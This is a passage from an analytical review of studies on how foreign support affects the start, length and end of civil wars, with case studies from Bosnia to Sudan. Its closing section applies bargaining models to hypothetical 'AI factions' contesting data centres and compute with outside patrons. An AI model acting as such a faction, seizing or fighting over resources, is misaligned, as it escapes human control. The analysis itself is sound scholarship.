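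Watanabe interprets the control as a measure of expectations, but it also corrects for selection. In the opening example, the predicted probability of support is 20 per cent for every lopsided war and 80 per cent for every even war. Comparing only wars with the same prediction removes the whole false gap of 43 months, although expectations play no part in the example. Watanabe's main result could therefore mean either that anticipation explains the longer wars or that patrons choose wars with features that make them long.

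On either interpretation, the result weakens the claim that sending support lengthens wars, but it does not show that the effect is zero. If a model predicts intervention well, few wars with a high predicted chance of intervention lack support, and few with a low predicted chance have it. If patrons had entered 95 of 100 even wars and 5 of 100 lopsided ones, the comparison would depend on only five unsupported even wars and five supported lopsided ones.

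### Whether predictions measure beliefs

These studies can measure only what combatants could reasonably have expected, not what they believed. *Building Reputation* (Mercier, Silve and Tremblay-Auger, 2023) quotes Dafoe and colleagues, who wrote in a review that beliefs are not directly observable and that people have psychological and strategic reasons to misstate them. For example, rebel leaders may tell their followers that help is coming without believing it.

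A statistical model's forecast can differ from what the combatants believed at the time. The model usually draws on wars from the whole period, so its forecast for a war in 1960 may use patterns nobody could have known until the 1990s. The forecast also leaves out things the combatants knew but the dataset does not record, such as a secret promise or a conversation with a foreign general.

The more serious problem is that a single forecast cannot show whether the two sides disagreed. Suppose that help would raise the rebels' chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7, and that fighting does each side damage worth 0.1 of what is at stake. In one war, both sides think help is 40 per cent likely and put the rebels' chance at 0.46, so they can settle. In another, the rebels think help is 80 per cent likely and the government thinks it impossible. The rebels put their chance at 0.62 and demand a share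 of at least 0.52, but the government puts it at 0.3 and offers at most 0.4. A model that predicted support in 40 per cent of such cases would give both wars the same score, although the two sides' expectations rule out a settlement only in the second.

*Do Major-Power Interventions Encourage the Onset of Civil Conflict?* uses data from the second half of the twentieth century to model the start of civil wars together with the major powers' later decisions to intervene, and infers what expectations among the combatants would explain both. The advantage is that these expectations must be consistent with how the powers behave in the model, including how they react to each other. However, the estimates depend on the combatants understanding the powers' behaviour about as well as the model describes it.

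The estimates suggest that a major power is generally more willing to intervene when others do, either because allies share the burden or because rivals compete for control. In simulations, the risk of civil war worldwide rose when the powers committed to intervening less, but changed little when they committed to intervening more. These results do not fit the view that the prospect of intervention mainly encourages rebellion.

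### Disputes that never become wars

Cunningham (2016), in *Preventing Civil War*, argues that the potential for large-scale outside intervention can deter conflict from starting. If expected support prevents some wars, studies of duration omit those cases. The disputes that still become wars are then likely to be unusual, perhaps because the rebels are especially determined.

Suppose there are 100 disputes in countries whose governments have a powerful protector and 100 in countries without one. In each group, five disputes involve rebels who will fight for 84 months whatever happens. Another 15 involve rebels who would fight for 12 months, but only if the government has no protector. The countries with protectors have five wars, each lasting 84 months. The others have 20 wars, which last 30 months on average. Protection has cut the total from 600 months of war to 420, but a researcher who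 looked only at the disputes that became wars would conclude that it nearly triples their length.

In *Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention*, Cetinyan tests his bargaining model on Minorities at Risk, a dataset of ethnic minorities that includes groups that did not rebel. He reports that the data support the model. Part of the support is that he found no relationship between a group's power and rebellion. This is weaker evidence than finding a relationship that the theory predicts, because crude measures of outside help could produce the same result.

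Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues raised a different objection in *Transborder Ethnic Kin and Civil War* (2013): the sample covers only groups already under threat, which could hide an effect of outside help. Suppose 40 of 100 groups with foreign backing come into open conflict with the state and enter the dataset, and 10 of these rebel. Of 100 groups without backing, 20 enter the dataset and five rebel. In the dataset, a quarter of each kind of group rebels, so backing seems to make no difference. Among all 200 groups, though, backing has doubled the rate of rebellion from 5 to 10 per cent.

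The omission could also hide evidence for Cetinyan's model. If a patron's backing persuades a government to treat a group well, the group may never count as at risk, and the data will miss some of the concessions that the model predicts.

### A patron's reputation and the government's concessions

Mercier and colleagues avoid some of these problems by including politically relevant groups whether or not they face discrimination. They study how a reputation for backing rebels influences governments. In their model, a potential sponsor faces several neighbouring governments in turn. Each government decides whether to give an ethnic group political representation. If it refuses, the sponsor decides whether to back a rebellion. Some sponsors care enough about the group to support it whatever the effect on their reputation, while others would do so only to influence the governments they will face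 later. The governments cannot tell which kind of sponsor they are facing.

Let *p* be the probability that the sponsor truly cares, as the governments see it, π the rebels' chance of winning with support, *C* the cost of a rebellion to the government, and *j* the number of governments that the sponsor has still to face, including the present one. The government concedes if

p > 1 / (π + C)^j

Suppose π is 0.5 and *C* is 0.75. When only one government is left, it concedes only if *p* is above 80 per cent. When five are left, 33 per cent is enough, and when ten are left, 11 per cent is enough. A sponsor with many neighbours has more to gain from looking dangerous, so governments take its threats seriously even if they doubt its sincerity.

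In the model, if *p* starts at 10 per cent, the sponsor backs the rebels after a refusal about 16 per cent of the time when it has three governments to face, and about 60 per cent of the time when it has nine. With 11, the government concedes, so there is no rebellion to support. The data may therefore show no support from the most intimidating sponsors.

To test the model, Mercier and colleagues built a dataset in which each row covers one ethnic group, the country where it lives, one neighbouring state and one year. Its 280,300 rows span 1946 to 2010 and cover 819 groups, 145 countries that could face a rebellion and 176 potential sponsors. They counted an ethnic tie when members of the group held power in the neighbouring state. The neighbour supported a rebellion by the group in 0.3 per cent of all rows and in just over 2 per cent of rows with a tie.

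They then asked whether a tied neighbour behaves differently when it has ties to more countries. The table gives the estimated effect of a tie to one more country. Each row removes more possible sources of bias than the one above it. They measured political inclusion on a scale from 0, for groups without power, to 2, for groups that dominate the government. The figures in brackets are p-values, the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no effect.

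| What the comparison holds constant | Chance of support | Political inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting features of each group, country and neighbour | +0.6 points (0.08) | +0.04 (0.06) |
| Also anything affecting the two countries in a given year | +0.8 points (0.04) | +0.06 (0.04) |
| Also whether the group holds power in the neighbouring state | +1.0 points (0.08) | +0.07 (0.06) |

An increase of one percentage point is large compared with a base rate of 2 per cent, but the evidence is only moderately strong because most of the p-values are just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The data also do not establish that support falls again once a sponsor has enough ties, because the uncertainty ranges for different numbers of ties overlap.

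The design is persuasive because some of the changes come from third countries. If an ethnic group becomes politically important in one neighbour of a potential sponsor, it is hard to see why that would make the sponsor back a different rebellion elsewhere, unless it cared about its reputation. The main weakness is that the same ethnic group may be involved in both places. Rising nationalism among a people spread over several countries could make them politically important in one country and attract support for their rebellion in another. Controlling for relations between two states in a given year would not remove an effect specific to one group.

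In a further analysis of 34,844 yearly observations of groups, having a potential sponsor abroad does not always help a group. With the strictest controls, each additional potential sponsor lowers a group's inclusion by 0.114, while each country to which a sponsor has ties raises it by 0.035. On these estimates, a group gains from another sponsor only if that sponsor has ties to at least four countries. This may be because governments distrust minorities with kin in power across the border, and concede only when the threat of support is serious enough.

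These results are closer to causal evidence than those of the two-step duration studies, because they are based on comparisons of the same group, country and potential sponsor over time. They support the claim that governments respond to the prospect of support before a war begins, but they do not measure how long wars last.

### Designs that come closer to an experiment

Studies of duration have had more difficulty finding changes in support that are independent of the war. Matching, which compares supported cases with similar unsupported ones, at least avoids comparing wars that have little in common. Potter and Scott describe how Gilligan and Sergenti used it to study the United Nations. Gilligan and Sergenti noticed that the UN had taken on a post-conflict role only after disputes with more than 148 battle deaths, so earlier estimates of its effect in smaller disputes were extrapolated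 from larger ones. In the matched cases, UN involvement after a war improved the chance of lasting peace, but involvement during a war did not help to end it.

Siegel finds that some kinds of support prolong separatist wars. Matching makes this finding more credible than a simple comparison would, but it can balance only the factors recorded in the data. If patrons know from their own intelligence which rebels can survive another five years, even closely matched groups will differ in their ability to survive.

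Researchers could also look for predictors of support that existed before the war. Johnson, Leeds and Savun (2024), in *Alliances and Civil War Intervention*, find that alliance commitments change the incentives for foreign support to governments and rebels, and can protect the domestic status quo. A treaty signed years earlier cannot be a response to battlefield events, so it is a better predictor than casualties. But states may seek allies because they fear rebellion, and patrons may prefer allies who look stable.

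Public treaties also show why expectations make instrumental variables hard to use. If combatants know about a treaty, it changes what they demand, whether they fight and how long they wait, even if the ally never sends anything. The same is true of a patron's elections, wealth and quarrels with the government. Anything visible to the combatants that makes support more likely can affect the war directly, as well as through the support that arrives.

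Studying an abrupt change in support that neither side foresaw would largely avoid this problem. But it would show only the effect of unexpected support, which may differ from that of expected support. If both sides counted on a patron's help when they decided to fight, they learn little when it arrives, and neither has a new reason to settle. Help that surprises the enemy can end the war quickly by leaving the enemy much weaker than it thought it was when the war began.

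## Case studies of promised, given and withdrawn support

Datasets rarely record what leaders believed when they chose to fight, or whether a patron left before or after its client began to lose. Close study of a single war can sometimes establish both, but it can't show the average effect of support, because nobody can observe the same war without the support, and scholars tend to study wars in which outsiders obviously mattered.

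### The moral hazard argument

In economics, moral hazard means that protection against a risk encourages people to take that risk. The owner of an insured car may park it somewhere less secure, or even arrange for someone to steal it. *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, by the political scientist Alan Kuperman, applies the idea to ethnic groups that hope for rescue from abroad.

Kuperman starts from the premise that most mass killing by governments is retaliation. In one count he cites, the victims' group had challenged the state's authority in at least 30 of 44 episodes between 1943 and 1988. The danger of retaliation helps explain why most groups that suffer discrimination don't rebel. In 1995, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged groups were fighting a sizeable rebellion. But if a group expects outsiders to stop atrocities, rebellion looks less dangerous and more likely to succeed.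 Kuperman argues that outside help usually comes too late, or is too weak, to protect civilians. If all of this is right, the prospect of rescue causes some massacres by encouraging groups to rebel.

The argument holds even if rebels are unsure of rescue. Suppose independence is worth 1 to a group, its present position is worth 0.1, and the harm from retaliation is 0.2. The group has a 5 per cent chance of winning alone and a 60 per cent chance with outside help. Rebellion is worthwhile if the group thinks help is more than about 45 per cent likely. If its leaders count only half of the harm, because most of it falls on other people, the threshold drops to about 27 per cent.

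Kuperman distinguishes reckless rebels, who accept the risk of retaliation, from fraudulent ones, who attack to provoke it. He counts anything from verbal condemnation to ground troops as humanitarian intervention if the main motive is to protect civilians. Even condemnation can encourage rebels if they expect stronger measures to follow.

### Bosnia and Kosovo

Kuperman tested the argument by interviewing at least a dozen Bosnian Muslim leaders and a similar number of Kosovo Albanians, and checking their accounts against press reports and the recollections of their political opponents. He asked whether they had failed to foresee retaliation, had expected it whatever they did, had thought they could win alone, or had counted on intervention.

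Bosnia's Muslim leaders twice came close to an agreement that might have prevented war. In July 1991, President Alija Izetbegović accepted terms for Bosnia to stay in a smaller Yugoslavia. In early 1992, he accepted a European plan to divide Bosnia into ethnic cantons before independence. The Muslim side soon abandoned both. Bosnia declared independence, and Serb forces seized about 70 per cent of its territory within weeks.

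Most of the leaders told Kuperman that they had expected a Serb attack and knew they could not defeat it alone. They believed that foreign governments would defend Bosnia if they recognised it. Haris Silajdžić, who later became prime minister, called the negotiations "a farce to buy legitimacy".

The timing of the secession fits this account. The Muslims held off seceding in 1991, when Serb forces were busy in Croatia, because other states were not yet ready to recognise Bosnia. They seceded in March 1992, although their military preparations were months from complete, because they feared the offer of recognition would lapse.

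Hope of rescue may also have prolonged the war in Bosnia. General Michael Rose, who commanded UN peacekeepers there, reported that the government turned down a ceasefire because images of its defeats won support in the West. By February 1993, Izetbegović had concluded that his expectations were too high and was willing to consider cantons again. The war still lasted until 1995, killed about 100,000 people, and ended with a territorial division similar to the one the Muslims had rejected.

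Most of the leaders interviewed, however, said they would have seceded even if they had known how little help would come, though only after acquiring more weapons and foreign support. One faction rejected the cantons because it feared they would lead to ethnic cleansing and partition. Hope of rescue therefore better explains when Bosnia seceded and how poorly armed it was than why it seceded.

In Kosovo, the Albanian majority lost its autonomy within Serbia in 1989 but followed a strategy of nonviolence for most of the next decade. In 1998, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) launched a full rebellion. One of its founders, Hashim Thaçi, later acknowledged that its leaders knew they were putting a great many civilian lives at risk. Another, Emrush Xhemajli, said the KLA's attacks had no military value and were meant to provoke Serbian forces into behaving more viciously.

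A press report from 1993, six years before NATO's intervention, described a plan to start a guerrilla war and wait for Western air power. Hindsight cannot explain this report, though it may lead rebel leaders interviewed after a victory to exaggerate their foresight. The plan could not go ahead until large numbers of weapons became available from Albania in 1997, so the timing of the rebellion reflects the supply of arms as well as the hope of intervention.

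Rugova, who led the nonviolent movement, also relied on foreign support but thought Kosovo would earn it by avoiding violence. The 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia left Kosovo out, which seemed to support the KLA's different view of what outsiders would reward.

NATO's threat to bomb Yugoslavia in October 1998 had opposite effects on the two sides in Kosovo. Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, agreed to a ceasefire and a partial withdrawal, while the Kosovo Liberation Army used the pause to reorganise and retake territory. Milošević then resumed the offensive. When NATO began bombing in March 1999, Serbian forces expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed about 10,000 people. Milošević gave in after 11 weeks of bombing.

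### Other ways that expected help can cause violence

Arman Grigorian, a political scientist who has studied Kosovo, accepts that threats of intervention can radicalise a minority but argues that this cannot explain violence on its own. His objection, as summarised in Şafak's *Dynamics of Civil War Under the Threat of Third-Party Intervention* (2014), is that the government can also see a public threat and should adjust its behaviour. The same reasoning underlies Cetinyan's model, in which foreseen support changes the terms of a settlement but not the chance of war.

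Grigorian also thinks that cases in which outsiders encouraged the rebels should not count as moral hazard. An insurer does not want its customers' cars to be stolen, whereas a foreign government that wants a rebellion is sponsoring the rebels rather than accidentally tempting them. This matters for Kuperman's evidence because some Albanians told him that foreign diplomats had privately urged them to fight. It is also unclear why outsiders who dislike provocation would offer help without making it conditional on restraint.

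Grigorian explains Kosovo differently, arguing that the parties did not know enough about each other's intentions. Milošević had reasons to doubt NATO's resolve, since President Clinton had publicly ruled out a ground war and the House of Representatives had backed sending peacekeepers by only 219 votes to 191. NATO's leaders expected a short bombing campaign to be enough, and few of them foresaw mass expulsions.

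R. Harrison Wagner agrees with Kuperman that the prospect of intervention may make violence more likely, but thinks the reasons have little to do with moral hazard. The two sides may disagree about what outsiders will do or who will bear the costs of a war, and so find no compromise that both prefer to fighting. Kuperman also cites Wagner's point that a government may immediately use more force to crush a rebellion before outsiders can act.

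Kuperman anticipates part of this criticism by listing six reasons why the prospect of intervention might encourage rebels without deterring the government, including wishful thinking, uncertainty and the government's desire to discourage other groups from rebelling. Some of these are failures of information, so Kuperman and his critics disagree more about terminology than about events.

The choice of explanation still affects policy. If rebels are exploiting a guarantee, outsiders should promise less or attach conditions. If the government and the rebels have different expectations, outsiders should make their intentions clearer to both. In Kosovo, a credible statement that NATO would protect civilians but would not help a rebellion might have done both. NATO would have found it hard to honour, however, because any attack on Serbian forces helped the KLA.

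### When threats prevent atrocities

*The Road to Hell?* (Kydd and Straus 2013) examines this trade-off with a formal model. The government and the rebels bargain first. If they fail to agree, the government chooses how many atrocities to commit, and then a third party decides whether to intervene. The threat of intervention can restrain the government, but it can also make war more attractive to the rebels by reducing their losses and improving their chances of winning.

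The harmful effect is smaller if the third party is relatively neutral and if decision makers face other adverse consequences. Kydd and Straus conclude that, with suitable institutions, stronger commitments to stop atrocities would reduce the number expected to occur.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that without any threat of intervention there is a 20 per cent chance of war, and that a war would kill 10,000 civilians. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths. A third party that favours the rebels might cut the toll of a war to 6,000 but raise the chance of war to 40 per cent, so the expected toll would rise to 2,400. If a more neutral third party cut the toll of a war by the same amount but raised the chance of war only to 25 per cent, the expected toll would fall to 1,500. Comparing only the wars that broke out would miss this difference, because a war would kill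 6,000 civilians in both cases.

In Şafak's model, the third party intervenes only if the government's violence passes a threshold. If the government knows the threshold and would lose enough from intervention, it keeps its violence just below it. Provoking the government is therefore more likely to bring intervention when the government is uncertain how much violence outsiders will tolerate, or when it does not much fear the settlement they would impose.

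*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (2022) supports part of Kuperman's case with a model in which interventions that make every war less destructive also make conflict more likely. Other kinds of intervention can promote peace. *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) points out that failing to intervene can also cause conflict, because it leaves aggressors undeterred. It proposes that outsiders may sometimes do best to intervene at random, so that neither side can count on them. A democratic government might find that policy hard to defend.

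Judgements about how intervention affected the war in Libya depend heavily on what would have happened without it. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, a policy brief on NATO's 2011 campaign, estimates that the intervention made the war about six times as long. The war lasted roughly eight months, so the estimate implies that Gaddafi would otherwise have won in about six weeks. His army was advancing quickly before the air strikes, which makes an early victory plausible. It is harder to know whether the rebels would then have given up or started a guerrilla war.

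### Thirty wars and how they ended

The end of support is usually easier to date than a leader's expectations. In *Civil War Termination*, James Fearon and David Laitin argue that researchers should look at changes in support, because wars with steady support may last about as long as wars without any. According to the paper, Regan's monthly data seem to record when the press reported an intention to give support, not whether the support arrived or when it stopped.

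Their model explains why a change might be needed to end a war. In each period of fighting, the stalemate continues with probability *p*. Otherwise, one side gains a decisive advantage, perhaps because a patron arrives or leaves. Sharing power is equivalent to the lottery described earlier, because the arrangement soon breaks down.

Let *c* be the cost to each side of another period of war, *d* the loss that a defeated side suffers in every later period, and *k* the winner's cost of eliminating the loser. As before, δ is the value of the next period relative to this one. A power-sharing deal that both sides prefer to war exists only if

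2c ≥ pd + k(1 − pδ)

Suppose control of the government is worth 1 per period, *c* is 0.1, *d* is 0.25, *k* is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. If the chance of continued stalemate is 50 per cent, the right side is 0.18 and the warring parties can agree to share power. If the chance is 90 per cent, the right side is 0.24, which is more than the 0.20 on the left, so they keep fighting, for ten periods on average.

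In this model, fighting has an advantage for both sides because it postpones the danger of elimination. The more stable the stalemate, the longer they can expect to postpone it. Matched foreign support can therefore make power-sharing less attractive even if it leaves the two sides' relative strength unchanged. Zartman's hurting stalemate would encourage a deal only if the losses from fighting outweighed the advantage of delay.

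To study what ends civil wars, Fearon and Laitin wrote short histories of the wars on a list sponsored by the American government and picked 30 at random. Random selection guards against choosing wars that fit the theory. Two of the entries each contained two separate rebellions, which made 32 conflicts. They found militarily significant foreign support in 25 of them, or 78 per cent.

Of the 23 conflicts that had ended, 15 did so after a change in foreign support, such as a patron leaving or a new one arriving, that experts considered important to the outcome. The table gives five examples in which a patron reduced its support or failed to deliver it.

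| War | Change in support | Main reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Yemen | Egypt withdrew its troops from the government's side in 1967 | Egypt's war with Israel | A coup, then power-sharing by 1970 |
| Ethiopia and Eritrea | The Soviet Union cut aid to the government in 1989 | Gorbachev's new foreign policy | Rebel victory in 1991 |
| Mozambique | South Africa dropped the rebel movement Renamo | The end of apartheid | A peace agreement in 1992 |
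| Shia revolt in Iraq | The United States withheld help that the rebels expected in 1991 | A preference for a stable Iraq | Defeat within weeks |
| Chad | France and Libya both stepped back in the early 1990s | Better relations with each other, and Libya's failures in Chad | Rebels accepted jobs and amnesties |

North Yemen and Mozambique are useful cases because the patrons left for reasons that had little to do with the local war. Most experts thought Renamo had won civilian support, so South Africa was not simply abandoning a movement about to lose. In both wars, the loss of outside support led to a compromise instead of immediate conquest. Saudi Arabia also reduced its help to the Yemeni rebels once Egypt's client had fallen, but the war still took almost three years to die down.

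In the Iraqi revolt, support was promised and then withdrawn. American officials had encouraged the rebels, but the government still had loyal troops in the south, and it crushed the revolt when help didn't come. The broken promise explains the defeat better than it explains the revolt, since many Iraqis had their own reasons to rebel.

Fearon and Laitin judged that causes outside the war drove the patrons' behaviour in 14 of 23 cases, and that events in the war drove it in six. These cases include eight ongoing wars in which foreign support was helping to sustain the fighting, so they are not the same as the 23 conflicts that had ended. The figures therefore do not show how many of the 15 important changes were independent of the war.

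A larger problem is that the study gives much less information about changes in support that did not end wars. Suppose the 23 wars lasted 200 years in total, and support changed in the 15 years when a change helped to end a war and in 20 other years. The chance of a war ending would then be 43 per cent in a year with a change and 5 per cent in a year without one. If support changed in 115 other years instead of 20, the chance would be about 11 per cent with or without a change. At least one such change occurred in Myanmar, where the study's table lists American and Thai support for the hill tribes as having ended, but the war continued.

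The experts also knew how each war had ended, which may have led them to give too much weight to the last important event before the end. The study is good evidence that changes in support can end wars and that such changes often appear in accounts of how wars ended. It does not establish how often a war would end if outside patrons withdrew their support.

### Angola after the patrons left

Rival foreign powers backed opposing sides in Angola from its independence in 1975. Cuba sent troops to help the government fight UNITA, led by Jonas Savimbi. In December 1988, Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed an accord that linked the withdrawal of Cuban troops to independence for neighbouring Namibia, which South Africa controlled.

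The accord didn't end the civil war. UNITA was not a party to it, and the two superpowers continued to arm their clients. A ceasefire in June 1989 soon collapsed. The government and UNITA finally signed the Bicesse Accords in May 1991, which provided for elections, a joint army and an end to foreign arms supplies. By then the Soviet Union was in crisis and neither superpower had much reason to continue the contest.

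This sequence suggests that the foreign soldiers did less to keep the war going than the supply of weapons and money did. It does not prove this, because two more years of fighting and the end of the Cold War also came between the two agreements.

When Savimbi lost the first round of the presidential election in September 1992, he rejected the result and returned to war. The new phase was among the most destructive of the conflict, although most of the original foreign support had gone. UNITA funded itself by selling diamonds, and the government by selling oil. Neither side had fully disarmed, and the small UN mission could not force them to. Fearon and Laitin use Angola as an example of power-sharing in which each side is really gambling on winning the election.

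The war ended in 2002, a few weeks after government soldiers killed Savimbi. The patrons' withdrawal had helped produce a peace agreement, but the combatants still had their income and still feared losing everything. Whether the withdrawal counts as a success depends on whether a dataset dates the end of the war to 1991 or 2002.

### Afghanistan in 1992 and 2021

President Najibullah's government survived for three years after the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Afghanistan in February 1989, though many observers had expected it to fall within months. Soviet money, fuel and weapons kept arriving, and the army held Jalalabad against a large rebel assault. Najibullah also used Soviet supplies to pay militias, including the forces of Abdul Rashid Dostum in the north.

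In September 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop arming the two sides in Afghanistan's civil war from the start of 1992. The Soviet Union dissolved that December. The militia leader Abdul Rashid Dostum turned against the Afghan government early in 1992, and Kabul fell in April.

The loss of Soviet aid probably explains when Najibullah's government collapsed, since it had survived without Soviet troops but fell within months of losing Soviet supplies. The aid ended because of a failed coup in Moscow and the break-up of the Soviet state, not because of events in Afghanistan. Losing it could have this effect only because Najibullah's coalition depended on payment. Ethnic disputes within the army and rivalry among its commanders also made defection more likely.

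Fighting continued after superpower support ended. Fearon and Laitin describe how the victorious factions then fought each other and how Pakistan supported the Taliban, which took Kabul in 1996. Whether the withdrawal shortened the war therefore depends on whether the fighting after April 1992 counts as a new war.

The Afghan government collapsed in 2021, before the last American troops had left. The United States had signed an agreement with the Taliban in February 2020 that set a date for withdrawal, and the Afghan government took no part in the negotiations. In April 2021, President Biden announced that the remaining troops would leave by September. The Taliban captured the first provincial capital of its final offensive on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August.

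American funding continued, and the Afghan forces were larger on paper than the Taliban, but they relied on American air support and on foreign contractors to maintain their aircraft. The withdrawal immediately reduced their capabilities and changed what soldiers expected. A soldier who believes the government will soon fall has little reason to die defending an outpost, so each surrender makes the next more likely. Many local commanders had negotiated with the Taliban before the final offensive.

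Corruption, unpaid wages and units that existed only on paper had also weakened the army before the withdrawal. These problems help explain why the government needed so much foreign help, but not why it collapsed in August 2021 after surviving with the same weaknesses for years. The contrast with Najibullah's government suggests that money alone may not be enough if an army is built around equipment it cannot maintain, though two cases with different armies and enemies cannot prove this.

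### Syria from foreign aid to the fall of Assad

Syria's war grew out of the government's repression of protests in 2011. By 2012, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Turkey were helping the rebels. Kydd recounts that senior American officials proposed arming moderate groups that summer. President Obama rejected the plan at first but later approved a covert programme. Iran and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah supported President Bashar al-Assad, and Hezbollah's fighters openly joined major battles in 2013.

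Patrons on both sides tended to respond to danger. Rebel advances in 2015 threatened areas vital to the government, and in September Russia began an air campaign that turned the war in Assad's favour. Government forces retook eastern Aleppo in December 2016. The United States ended its covert programme in 2017, after the rebels it backed had lost much of their territory. Someone who saw only that the rebels did badly after American support stopped could easily confuse cause and effect.

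In *Penalizing Atrocities*, Kydd (2022) argues that American aid in Syria failed to bring about negotiations because a balance of power prolongs wars, as in his earlier model. He argues that threats and limited strikes, by contrast, deterred the use of chemical weapons. Events only partly support this second claim. Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons after an American threat in 2013, but its forces launched more chemical attacks, including one with sarin in 2017 that led to American missile strikes.

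From March 2020, a ceasefire arranged by Russia and Turkey largely froze the front in the north-west. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that controlled much of Idlib province, began an offensive towards Aleppo. They took the city within days. Hama fell on 5 December, and Assad fled to Russia on 8 December as rebels entered Damascus.

Assad's patrons had become much less able to help. Russia was using most of its forces in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah in a war that reached a ceasefire on the day the offensive began. Iran was also under pressure from Israel. These changes came largely from other conflicts, so Syria is a better test of the effects of lost support than a war in which patrons gave up on a losing client.

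Russia did not withdraw from Syria before the 2024 rebel offensive, and its aircraft bombed the rebels as they advanced. Iran began to evacuate personnel only when the government was already close to collapse. Russia and Iran mainly failed to send the extra help that had saved Assad earlier. They may have held back partly because the army refused to fight, since air strikes cannot hold a city after its defenders leave.

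Other causes were specific to Syria. Years of economic decline had left government soldiers poorly paid, while HTS had built a more disciplined force and acquired drones. Turkey had long protected the rebels' territory. The Syrian army was in such poor condition that Assad needed rescuing within a week, and nobody rescued him because his patrons had weakened. These two problems had a larger effect together than either would have had alone, so no specific percentage of the outcome can be attributed to the loss of support.

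### A short war in Congo and a long one in Sudan

A civil war can be short even when both sides have foreign backing. In the Republic of the Congo (Congo-Brazzaville), fighting broke out in June 1997 between President Pascal Lissouba's forces and a militia loyal to former president Denis Sassou Nguesso. They fought over the capital for four months without a decisive result. Angola then sent troops and aircraft to help Sassou Nguesso, and his side won in mid-October.

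Angola acted because Lissouba had links with UNITA, which used Congolese territory for supplies, and with separatists from the Angolan province of Cabinda. Lissouba's foreign supporters could not match a neighbouring army that was willing to fight in the capital. This kind of intervention passes the threshold in the Lanchester model. It also fits Anderson's argument about escalation, since Angola had no powerful rival patron to fear.

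Most studies would still label this intervention balanced, although the support was very unequal and the decisive part came at the end. After the victory, fighting resumed in 1998 and continued into 1999.

Sudan's war began in April 2023 and is still under way in 2026. The army, led by Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, is fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo. In January 2024, a United Nations panel of experts said there were credible allegations that the United Arab Emirates was sending weapons to the RSF through eastern Chad. The Emirates deny arming the RSF and say their flights carried humanitarian aid.

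News organisations have reported that Sudan's army received drones from Iran and Turkey and has Egypt's support. Egypt has denied the RSF's accusation that Egyptian aircraft bombed RSF fighters. Sudan's government took the Emirates to the International Court of Justice in 2025, but the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether the accusations were true. Because governments can keep their support secret, a researcher who counted only publicly confirmed support would probably misclassify the war.

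Talks to end Sudan's civil war have repeatedly failed. The United States and Saudi Arabia arranged negotiations in Jeddah in May 2023, but neither side kept to the resulting agreements. The army stayed away from talks in Switzerland in August 2024. In September 2025, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates proposed a three-month humanitarian truce and said that outside military support was prolonging the war.

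The RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, in October 2025. In November it said it accepted a truce. Burhan rejected the mediators' proposal and objected to the Emirates' role, and the fighting continued.

The talks illustrate Cunningham's point about patrons' consent, except that here some of the states accused of taking sides are also mediators. Their participation could help, because they have influence over the armies, but it gives each army a reason to distrust the terms. The sequence of events does not show whether foreign weapons caused the talks to fail. Both commanders may have expected to win without a deal, and each has reason to fear what the other would do after a ceasefire. Sudan's gold also gives both armies their own income, as oil and diamonds did in Angola, so ending foreign deliveries would not necessarily end the war.

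## What could carry over to conflicts among AI factions

The civil war data contain no AI factions, so any lesson drawn from them about such conflicts is an argument by analogy. An AI faction is a group of AI systems whose aims conflict with those of another such group and which can hold or contest resources. Its patron could be a state, a firm or another AI system, and could supply computing power (compute), money, electricity, network access or legal standing, such as the right to own property.

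The bargaining models carry over more easily than the statistics. They require only two sides that dispute something and would lose by fighting over it. A hazard ratio estimated from wars such as those in Angola and Afghanistan is no basis for predicting how long two groups of AI systems would fight.

Little of the writing on AI conflict discusses patrons. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to war between AI systems and people, including civil war. Goldstein treats outsiders mainly as a remedy, since foreign states could commit in advance to intervene against an AI revolution in a weak state. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists compute among the things AI systems might bargain over, but covers only two agents and assumes that neither has private information.

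### Two factions and their patrons

Suppose factions A and B each run part of a group of data centres and dispute control of the whole, which is worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side loses 0.1. B has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so both prefer any deal that gives B between 0.2 and 0.4 to fighting. A firm could lend B enough compute to raise its chance to 60 per cent.

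If both factions are certain of this help, the range moves to between 0.5 and 0.7, A concedes 0.5, and the factions don't fight. This is Cetinyan's result, which can fail when help is secret, temporary or tied to victory.

If only B knows whether the firm will help it, A has to guess. An offer of 0.5 guarantees peace and leaves A with 0.5. An offer of 0.2 leaves A with 0.8 if the firm won't help B, but leads to a fight worth 0.3 to A if it will. A does better on average with the low offer as long as it thinks help is less than 60 per cent likely. If the true chance is 40 per cent and A knows this, A makes the low offer and the factions fight 40 per cent of the time.

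Now suppose the data centres will produce 0.1 a week for ten weeks, and both sides know that the firm will withdraw after the first week. Fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B. If B waits, A can hand over the first week's output, worth 0.1, but after the withdrawal A has no reason to give B more than a later fight would be worth, which is 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.17. B fights now because waiting would bring it at most 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.27. If the firm's help wore off gradually instead, so that B's chance of winning fell by 4 percentage points a week, A could prevent a fight by handing over nearly all of the first week's output and a smaller share in later weeks.

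Finally, suppose a second firm backs A and restores the original odds, and the two firms cover most of the costs, so that each faction loses only 0.02 by fighting. The only deals both factions would accept now give B between 0.28 and 0.32. If B thinks its chance of winning is 35 per cent and A thinks B's chance is 30 per cent, B demands at least 0.33 and A refuses to give more than 0.32. Without the firms' support, the factions could have disagreed by the same amount and still accepted any deal that gave B between 0.25 and 0.4. Matched support would make a settlement fragile here for the same reason as in a civil war.

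### Whether a rival can see the support

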